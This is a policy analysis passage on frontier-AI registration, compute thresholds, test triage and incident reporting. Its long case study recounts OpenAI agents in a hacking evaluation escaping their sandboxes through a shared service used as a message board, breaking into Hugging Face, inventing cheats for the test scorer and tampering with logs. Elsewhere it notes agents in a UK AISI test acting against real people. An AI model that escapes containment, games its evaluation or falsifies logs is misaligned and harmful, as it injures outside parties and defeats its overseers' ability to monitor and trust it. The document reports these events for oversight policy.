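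The testing period adds no warning time for dangers inside the company, because staff and their AI agents may be using the model by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal regulation from a Washington advocacy group, finds evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels of ability before any public release. For these dangers, officials should count only the days until training ends as warning time, and perhaps fewer, since a company can try out unfinished versions of a model before then.

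### How well compute predicts what a model can do

A hundred days' notice is useful only if officials can tell that a new model needs their attention when the previous few did not. Before training ends there are no final test results, so they must rely mainly on compute. Mulani and Whittlestone thought compute would help officials forecast what future models could do. It was a sensible place to start, since larger runs have generally produced better models, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that compute leaves out a great deal.

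Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore calls compute "an imperfect proxy for capability" and wants the regulator to review its threshold on a fixed cycle until it can define frontier models by what they can do. Some capable models could fall below the threshold and go unregistered, but their abilities would not usually surprise officials, because a larger model could probably do the same things a year earlier. Officials would already know that an ability existed, but not how many other companies now had it.

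Changes in training method can be more of a surprise. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. An official who extended the non-reasoning trend would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

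Much of that improvement came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer, neither of which would appear in a notice about the size of the main training run. The earliest model in Epoch AI's reasoning series is o1-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small, cheap model. An official who looked only for the largest runs could easily have overlooked it.

A developer can also get more out of a model after training ends by using more computing power for each answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Across all the tests it produced 275 million tokens, or fragments of text, almost four times the median for competing models. It might well have scored lower with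 less time per task. Officials could not have learned from a filing about its training how long the company or its customers would let it run.

Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and divide a long job into steps, further complicates early warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that today's systems get their abilities from the model, the scaffolding and the computing together, and recommends that the government review developers instead of individual models. This supports New York's decision to register companies, but only if its new AI office can ask them what they are building.

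A jump in mathematics scores shows how little a compute figure might have helped. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest level is Tier 4. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4, and later that year the company's Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent. Officials who knew the training compute of both Anthropic models could have worked out how much larger the second run was, but they would have had no good way to predict from that ratio that the new model would solve most of the problems the old one could not.

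The jump was probably less abrupt than these two scores suggest. Anthropic released other models between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. And when every problem in a test is very hard, models will score near zero for a long time and then improve quickly, even if their ability has risen steadily. But the abilities that officials worry about may also jump suddenly, because a model that can complete nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack is not much use to an attacker until it can complete the tenth.

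### Forecasting from past trends

Overall progress has been easier to predict than particular abilities. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April 2025, and adding 14 points a year to that gives about 169 for November 2026. By this rough calculation, Fable 5.2 arrived four months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. An official who simply extended the trend in a straight line would have been wrong by a few months. That is a decent forecast for most purposes, but the error is about as long as the warning that the notices in the table above would give.

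Officials could correctly predict a model's overall score on the index and still be badly wrong about how useful or dangerous it would be at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index.

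A company might forecast its own models better than outsiders can, because it sees unreleased models and internal results. But its leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, whatever they have seen. Officials could check the accuracy of such forecasts with little effort by asking each developer, on the registration form, to predict its model's scores on a few standard tests, and then comparing the predictions with the results. After a few models, they would know whose predictions to trust. Mulani and Whittlestone's report is already close to this, because it includes scores on the tasks that the company expects the model to perform.

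### When AI does the research

Forecasts based on past trends would become less reliable if the pace of research changed. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in one week of September 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models were doing more of the work of building the next version. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a disagreement over whether researchers' current use of AI is the start of this process or ordinary use of a tool, with people still directing the work.

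Even if AI only helps a company find better training methods in weeks instead of months, each new model may improve on the last by more than officials expect from its compute. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments could then be slow to recognise new threats, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and miss the chance to prepare defences. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up research in this way is inside the companies. No current registration or notification duty directly requires companies to report that evidence. California's summaries of the risks from internal use might include it, but they don't have to.

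In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring major developers to tell federal officials whether they use their own AI to develop new models, and how extensively, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal came while a new federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

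The group's August blueprint for such disclosure borrows from the rules for listed companies, which file financial reports every quarter and must announce important events within days. A developer would likewise report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would have four business days to report a material change. The main figure would be the share of computing that the company devotes to AI working autonomously, for each of several kinds of research. The company would also report what proportion of that work a person had checked. Estimates harder to audit, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures.

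The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. The duty would cover any developer that had started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the revenue tests in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, this test would include a well-funded start-up with no customers. A company could face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Congress could adopt the disclosure duty without the rest of the blueprint, which goes far beyond registration and includes binding safety standards and emergency powers.

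Suppose a company reported that autonomous AI had used 10 per cent of its research computing in the spring and 60 per cent by the autumn. Officials would have good reason to expect its next model sooner than the trend implied, and could ask for details before the company had planned the training run. A notice about the training run would come too late for that. It would also be useful for officials to know if the share kept rising while the models improved no faster than before. Americans for Responsible Innovation want the filings partly to settle whether automated research leads to runaway progress or stalls, a question neither side can settle with public information.

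However, the figure measures how much computing the AI uses, not whether its work is any good. A company could report a dramatic rise by having agents run thousands of pointless experiments. The developer would also be the first to judge what counted as autonomous work or a material change, unless the regulator defined both in detail.

Companies could at least measure it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could log the hours, chip type, model and purpose of every job its chips run, then total the hours for research and for serving customers. Their aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, which gives companies more reason to cheat than a confidential report would. They accept that simple logs would not hold up against such cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. A rise from 10 to 60 per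 cent would be clear even with a much larger error.

### Which jumps a filing can foreshadow

A training notice works best as a warning of jumps that come from scale alone. If a company began a run ten times larger than any before it, officials would know weeks or months ahead that an unusual model might be coming, and roughly when. They would get some false alarms, because a very large run can produce a disappointing model. They would also have to ignore most of the notices they received. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so one more company crossing that line will mean little by itself. Officials need the compute figure for each run to see which ones stand out.

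Details of the training data could give similar warning of a jump in one field, such as biology, even if the model is fairly small. But this would work only if the registration threshold were low enough to cover the model and someone in the government could recognise what was unusual about the data.

If the law requires developers to report only training runs for new models, officials may see nothing when a developer improves an existing model through further training. They would at least know that the company was putting serious resources into post-training if the law also covered large amounts of it. Quarterly reports on research automation could give an earlier but vaguer signal, because they might show that a company's progress was about to speed up before anyone knew which model would benefit.

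A government cannot use training notices to predict jumps in capability that come from better scaffolding or longer thinking time. The model may have been on the register for months, and the improvement could come from a customer. To find these jumps, a government would have to keep retesting registered models.

The hardest case is a new training method that works much better than anyone outside the company expects, as training models to reason did in 2024. The notice for such a model could look ordinary. Officials would learn what it could do only from the developer's test results, so their only warning might be the month before release that Mulani and Whittlestone ask for. If the company never released the model, they might get no warning at all.

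## Directing limited testers and inspectors

A government has to test models to catch the jumps in capability that training notices miss. No government has enough testers to examine every model thoroughly. Registration could help a government decide where to send its testers, but only if there are more models than it can test and the filings give some indication of which ones are dangerous.

### From a list to a test

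An inspector needs a list of what exists before choosing what to inspect. Without a list, testers go to the models they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that companies advertise. An institute that has tested 15 models without such a list also can't tell whether it has covered nearly all the important ones or only a small fraction.

Officials then rank the list by expected risk, which is the chance that a model is dangerous multiplied by the harm it could do. A model with a 5 per cent chance of being able to help somebody make a pathogen might rank above one with a 50 per cent chance of being able to write convincing scam emails. Officials test from the top down until they run out of time, and use the results to revise the ranking. If tests show that a model can carry out most of a cyberattack alone, its successor should move up, and so should models that other companies trained in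 a similar way. A reassuring result moves a model down, at least until its developer trains it further or gives it new tools.

Large training compute would move a model up the priority list, especially if it far exceeded that of any model already tested. So would a plan to deploy the model internally, where no outsider would notice if it misbehaved. Officials should also look at earlier test results for the model and its predecessor. Weak security matters because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards.

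OpenAI has proposed similar priorities. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would have independent assessors look early on at highly capable internal deployments, model security, and progress towards AI that improves itself. Khan (2026) annotates the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

Existing laws give officials few of these facts. A notice under Article 52 of the EU AI Act usually states a model's training compute, but New York's register lists only companies' owners and addresses, so officials can't use it to rank companies by the danger of their models.

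Filings matter most for ranking models that nobody outside the company can use. Once a model is on sale, testers can put hundreds of questions to it and have software score the answers, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done to assess models quickly. They can then keep slower tests, such as simulated cyberattacks with several steps, for the models that do worryingly well. They can't run even a quick test on an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, so they have to rank it from what the developer files.

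### A worked example

Suppose 4 of 20 models are hazardous and testers have time to test only 4. If they choose at random, each hazardous model has a 0.2 chance of being tested, so they find 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 hazardous models on average. Now suppose the filings let them rank the models well enough that each hazardous one has a 0.6 chance of being in the top four. The same staff then find 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 on average, three times as many. Testers choosing at random would need time for 12 models to find that many.

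Even with the ranking, an average of 1.6 hazardous models go untested. The example also assumes that testers recognise every hazardous model they examine. If they recognised only half, the average number identified would fall to 0.4 without the ranking and 1.2 with it.

In general, testers who use the ranking find H × (p − K/N) more hazardous models on average than testers who choose at random. Here H is the number of hazardous models, p is the probability that the ranking selects any one of them for testing, K is the number of tests and N is the number of models. If filings do not predict hazard, p equals the chance rate of 4/20, or 0.2, and the gain is zero. The gain could be negative if the developers of hazardous models wrote especially unremarkable filings. In that case p might fall to 0.1, and testers would find an average of 0.4 hazardous models, half as many as by choosing at random.

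The gain also shrinks or disappears when there are only a few models. With 4 models and time for 4 tests, testers can examine every model, so a ranking doesn't help. With 5 models, 1 of them hazardous, and the same 4 tests, testers choosing at random would find the hazardous model 80 per cent of the time, so even a perfect ranking adds only 20 percentage points.

### Whether filings predict danger

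For AI models, any value of p is a guess. Workplace safety offers better evidence because its inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that aimed inspections at dangerous workplaces but allocated some of them at random. The study could therefore compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA did not inspect. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

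They then used machine learning to simulate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen its targets differently. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors wherever an inspection would prevent the most. Sending them wherever the most injuries were likely would have worked nearly as well.

That is encouraging for AI triage, since OSHA was already targeting dangerous workplaces and could still have done much better. It also suggests that officials might get most of the benefit by ranking models by danger, without estimating how much good each test would do. But the doubling is the top of a simulated range. The researchers also had injury figures to predict from, while an AI institute has a few dozen sets of test results and a short list of serious incidents, so its ranking would depend mostly on judgement.

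Officials could improve that judgement by choosing some tests at random, as OSHA did. If they test only the models they already suspect, they never find out what they are missing. In the worked example, testers might spend three tests on the top of the ranking and choose the fourth at random from the other 17 models. If the ranked tests were as productive as before, they would find 1.8 hazardous models, and the random test would add about 0.13. The total would be about 1.9 instead of 2.4, so testers would find roughly half a hazardous model fewer per round in exchange for learning whether their ranking works. Random tests would also discourage developers from writing filings to keep a model low on the list. With so few tests a year, however, officials would learn slowly.

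Relying on what companies report about themselves can also misdirect inspectors. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), targeting by injury rate alone led OSHA to many firms that turned out to be following all the rules. It missed dangerous firms that reported their injuries inaccurately, and others whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. Similarly, a dangerous frontier model could easily have a clean record until its first serious incident.

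The University of Pennsylvania researchers expected financial trouble and breaches of other rules to be better warning signs. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be late filings or a compute figure that conflicts with outside estimates of how many chips the company owns.

### Sorting chemical plants

The United States has used filings for triage on a large scale. Until July 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme that aimed to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. It covered anyone who held, or planned to hold, more than a set quantity of any of over 300 chemicals (CISA, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*).

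A site had 60 days after acquiring such a chemical to complete an online survey called a Top-Screen, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process*. Officials used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged in. High-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan. Inspectors checked most plans on site before approving them, and returned later to check that the site was following them. A site that changed its chemicals or operations might have to file again because, according to CISA's *CFATS Resubmitting a Top-Screen Fact Sheet*, the change could alter its tier.

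Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, reports in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that the agency screened more than 40,000 sites and judged 3,200 of them, or 8 per cent, to be high-risk. It carried out about 160 inspections a month, enough to visit every high-risk site in 20 months. Visiting all 40,000 would have taken almost 21 years. More than a third of inspections found gaps in security, so the ranking was probably sending inspectors to sites worth visiting. Inspectors would also have to visit low-risk sites to show how much better the ranking was than chance.

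Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. Officials still had their old records, but sites no longer had to report new chemicals. Four months later, Murray wrote that CISA had no accurate national picture of where the dangerous chemicals were, and estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired chemicals that needed closer protection. Local emergency services could no longer learn about new sites from CISA, and inspectors could visit only sites that asked for help.

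Murray was urging Congress to restore the programme, and the figure of 200 is an estimate of something officials could no longer observe. The lapse does show how quickly a list can go out of date when filing stops, but not how useful the list would be without CISA's power to require security plans, because that power ended at the same time.

### How many models governments can test

British and American AI testers need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, much as the chemical inspectors needed consent after the lapse. The American testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft,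 and xAI* dates CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. If testing began then, CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month. The number of separate models may be lower, since testers can evaluate the same model more than once.

It is hard to say whether CAISI has kept up that pace. By November 2026 it had a new name, no permanent leader and a small budget, and had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check how it chooses models either. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

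Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, or about 14 a year, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The annual report of the science department that runs it, DSIT (2026), also gives the total as more than 30, so the institute's recent pace is unclear.

Testing capacity can also shrink suddenly. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

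Good tests also require increasing amounts of computing power. AISI found that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more of it, so a test that allows too little can make a model look less capable than it is. An institute with a fixed amount of computing power must therefore choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few properly.

Even with spare testers, the British institute has no legal power to make companies share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. On September 25, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days later, so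 it had not lost all access to the company's models, though it may have tested a version already on sale. With a register, its staff could at least have known which models they were not seeing, but they would still have needed the companies' permission to test them.

### Five companies whose names everyone knows

Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier laboratories, and CAISI has agreements with five companies. A register of five well-known companies would barely help officials decide where to send testers and inspectors first, because they already know whom to ask.

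Testers examine models, which outnumber developers. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP between February 2025 and the start of 2027, or roughly 15 a year, close to the British institute's past rate of 14. With full access, the institute could have given nearly every model above the threshold some kind of test, so ranking them would have added little.

This is likely to change soon. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models by the start of 2030 means about 57 new models a year, four times as many as the British institute has tested annually. Officials would then resemble the testers in the worked example, who had time for one model in five.

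They may be there already, because these figures count each model once. Khan notes that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions of each model and use more of them internally. If 15 models a year each had four versions worth testing, testers would have 60 to choose from. Outsiders can't count the internal versions, so a register that included them would help much more than one that listed only companies or released models.

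Other developers' models also need the same testers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can find and test these models without a filing, but they still need people to run the tests. The British and American institutes have sometimes shared this work, as they did with Kimi K3, another downloadable model.

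### When testers miss the deadline

A law can require testing without providing enough testers. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If 20 models were due for evaluation at once and CAISI could finish only 4 in time, the other 16 could be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

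Under such a law, the order in which CAISI tested models would determine which ones went without a full evaluation, so it would benefit from knowing what was coming. Suppose it can finish two evaluations a month, the deadline is 30 days, and three models arrive in the same week. If it had received training notices a hundred days earlier, it could have asked one developer for an early version or borrowed testers from another agency. Failing that, it could at least have chosen to leave the model that worried it least without a full evaluation. With only a list of companies, like New York's, it might not learn of the clash until the third model arrived.

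## Readiness to respond to incidents

When an AI model does something dangerous, officials need to know which company is responsible, whom to call there, and which models it runs and where. A register can record these facts before an incident. Officials also need to know what the model did, how far it got and whether it has stopped. Nobody can file that in advance, so they learn it from the developer's incident report.

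California requires incident reports but has no register, and the reports contain few background facts about the model or its developer. Under SB 53, whose text appears on the legal site Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form need not include the model's name, the places where it runs, or a telephone number. The Office of Emergency Services could add those questions, but a developer usually has 15 days to file, and responders need the answers on the first day.

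### The first hours

Suppose a hospital's security staff find an AI agent moving through their network late on a Saturday. They trace it to a large AI developer and call a state emergency office.

Without a register, the duty officer must first find someone at the developer who is available and authorized to talk. The company's website may offer a press office and a form for reporting software flaws. The officer might get through within an hour using personal contacts, or might have to wait until Monday. The officer can ask which model is responsible and where else it is running only after reaching the right person.

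A register like New York's would give the officer the name of a contact who must answer official inquiries, so the officer could call at once. If the register also listed models and data centres, the officer would know what else the company was running. Another copy of the same model, with a similar task, may be attacking somebody else, so the officer could ask the developer to check the other copies and could warn the cloud companies that host them.

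Even a very good register wouldn't show why the agent attacked the hospital, what it had copied or how to remove it from the hospital's systems. People have to work that out from the hospital's and the developer's computer logs. The officer must also decide how serious the incident is, with little agreed guidance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

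The hospital in this example has a big advantage because it knows whose agent it has found. Intruders don't usually identify themselves. If the hospital didn't know, the officer could only call every developer on the list, and even that would fail if the culprit were a criminal using a downloaded model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, found that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, but it couldn't tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know either.

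OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to see their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. A research model that only a few staff used and OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved.

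In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to May. The agents could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and wrote their own, and agents began using the service as a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

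OpenAI had two more chances to notice how serious this was. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the service as a message board and a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service crashed late on July 4, and responders found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

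A day later, agents had found another way out. On July 10 one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. On July 11 agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. By July 13 they had also downloaded four private code repositories.

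OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had worked out a universal way to cheat at ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

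When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21, it described models going to extreme lengths to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The investigators' account, published five weeks later, was fuller but still left out a good deal. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the security failures.

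### Who told the government

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to tell the authorities. It stopped the intrusion itself, and on July 16 it published an account saying that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

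On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of its data. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its own research systems. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

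It is less clear when OpenAI spoke to the federal government. On July 23 The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the bureau declined to comment. That day a White House official told Reuters that President Trump's top technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Rozen. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. So the White House knew of the incident within three days of OpenAI's discovery, though it may have learned of it from the public announcement.

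California seems to have relied on public information about the incident. The state legislature held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10, and the background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites OpenAI's website.

### What a register would have added

From July 16 to July 20, law enforcement knew about the attack, but nobody knew whose agents had carried it out. With a list of frontier developers and their emergency contacts, an official could have asked each company whether it was running hacking tests and whether any of its agents had contacted Hugging Face. Those questions might have prompted someone at OpenAI to revisit the July 5 findings.

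An earlier answer would have been useful even though the attack on Hugging Face was over. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. This probably would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests on July 17.

However, OpenAI's staff were already discussing the attack with Hugging Face on July 17 and did not suspect their own agents. They might well have told an official, in good faith, that OpenAI was not involved. An official could also have found phone numbers for the handful of leading developers without a register. A list of companies could, at most, have prompted an official to ask and given someone a duty to answer.

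A register that included internal models might have helped more. In its first announcement, OpenAI described the main model involved as a "pre-release model", which suggests that it was due for public release. A week later, the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Officials deciding how urgently to respond would have wanted to know that on the first day, and could have learned it from a register.

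But the model probably would not have been in any existing or proposed register. New York's register will list only companies. Under the design by McKernon and colleagues, developers file before public deployment, so OpenAI would never have filed for this model. Under the EU's rules, a developer could argue that it need not give notice of a model it does not release.

OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of other copies of the model. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down everything running that family of models, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more version, which had been getting little use. The company could not have told a government about a version it had lost track of. A duty to file an up-to-date inventory might have forced OpenAI to keep one, which in this case it would have needed more than officials did.

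### Why SB 53 did not cover it

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law, then seven months old, was meant to keep the state informed about serious incidents at companies like OpenAI.

The reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and it was not a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. The legislature chose the narrow wording deliberately. One amendment to the bill, listed in a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the broader wording, a loss of control might have counted before anybody got hurt.

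The one category that requires no harm, a model's deception of its developer, is less clear-cut because it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED takes the exclusion to cover the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and agents that tamper with logs are arguably deceiving the company that reads them. Snow also testified more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. A lawyer for the state could reasonably argue that OpenAI owed it a report, though it would be harder to prove that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, as the law also requires. A reporting rule that needs this much argument during an incident is poorly designed.

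A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That reasoning is sensible when a criminal steals an employee's password, but much less convincing when the company's own AI agents carry out the attack.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had broken into outside organisations, and Reuters later connected OpenAI to a case in May in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Without a duty to report, officials hear about the cases that companies choose to disclose or that journalists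 uncover. A register of developers wouldn't change that, because it would list the companies that might have had incidents without recording whether they had.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A register would have answered that question, because the state can't easily check for missing reports when it has no list of the companies that should be sending them.

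### Reporting deadlines and the speed of the attack

If the law had covered what the agents did, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, which takes effect in 2027. The deadlines would have depended on which event counted as discovering the incident.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
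| May 26: a team sees agents using the message board and the internet | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: responders find that agents control the package service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

If the reporting period began on July 20, neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline would have made a difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. If it began on July 5, a 72-hour report would have reached officials three days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, while a 15-day report would have arrived a week after the attack ended. New York's shorter deadline is therefore an improvement, but only if the law covers near misses inside the company as well as attacks on outsiders.

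It is hard to know what officials would have done with a report on July 8. It would have described how agents broke into a service on OpenAI's own network and how the company found and fixed the problem. OpenAI's responders knew much more than any official could have learned from a short form, and they had just allowed the tests to resume. A less experienced official would probably have filed the report without following up. An experienced one might have asked why agents were leaving each other messages, the significance of which OpenAI's incident leaders missed at the time.

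Once the attack had begun, no deadline in either law was short enough to help. The agents needed less than 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. California's 24-hour rule applies only when somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if it had applied, and the 24 hours had started with the first command on July 11, the agents would have had administrator access to several clusters 11 hours before the deadline. People familiar with the attack told Bloomberg that a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A 15-day deadline makes more sense for an attack that takes weeks.

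This is the best argument for keeping standing facts on file as well as requiring reports. An official can look up a contact or a list of models in minutes, at any stage of an incident, without waiting for the developer to notice that something is wrong. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, or even 24, doesn't help an official who hears from the victim first, as the FBI did.

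### Proposed repairs

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

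The monitoring requirement addresses the main failure in July, when nobody put the warning signs together. OpenAI concluded in its report that the system-level guardrails it uses on its public products would have detected the attack, but it had not applied them to these tests. The proposed definition is weaker. It would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but, on its most natural reading, not the agents' takeover of the package service, which began on June 26, because OpenAI ran that service itself. California would still have had no warning before the attack.

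OpenAI may have had other motives as well. The company says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, pointed out that smaller competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. That is a reason to look carefully at who would pay for monitoring, but a weaker argument against a wider reporting duty, since a short report costs very little.

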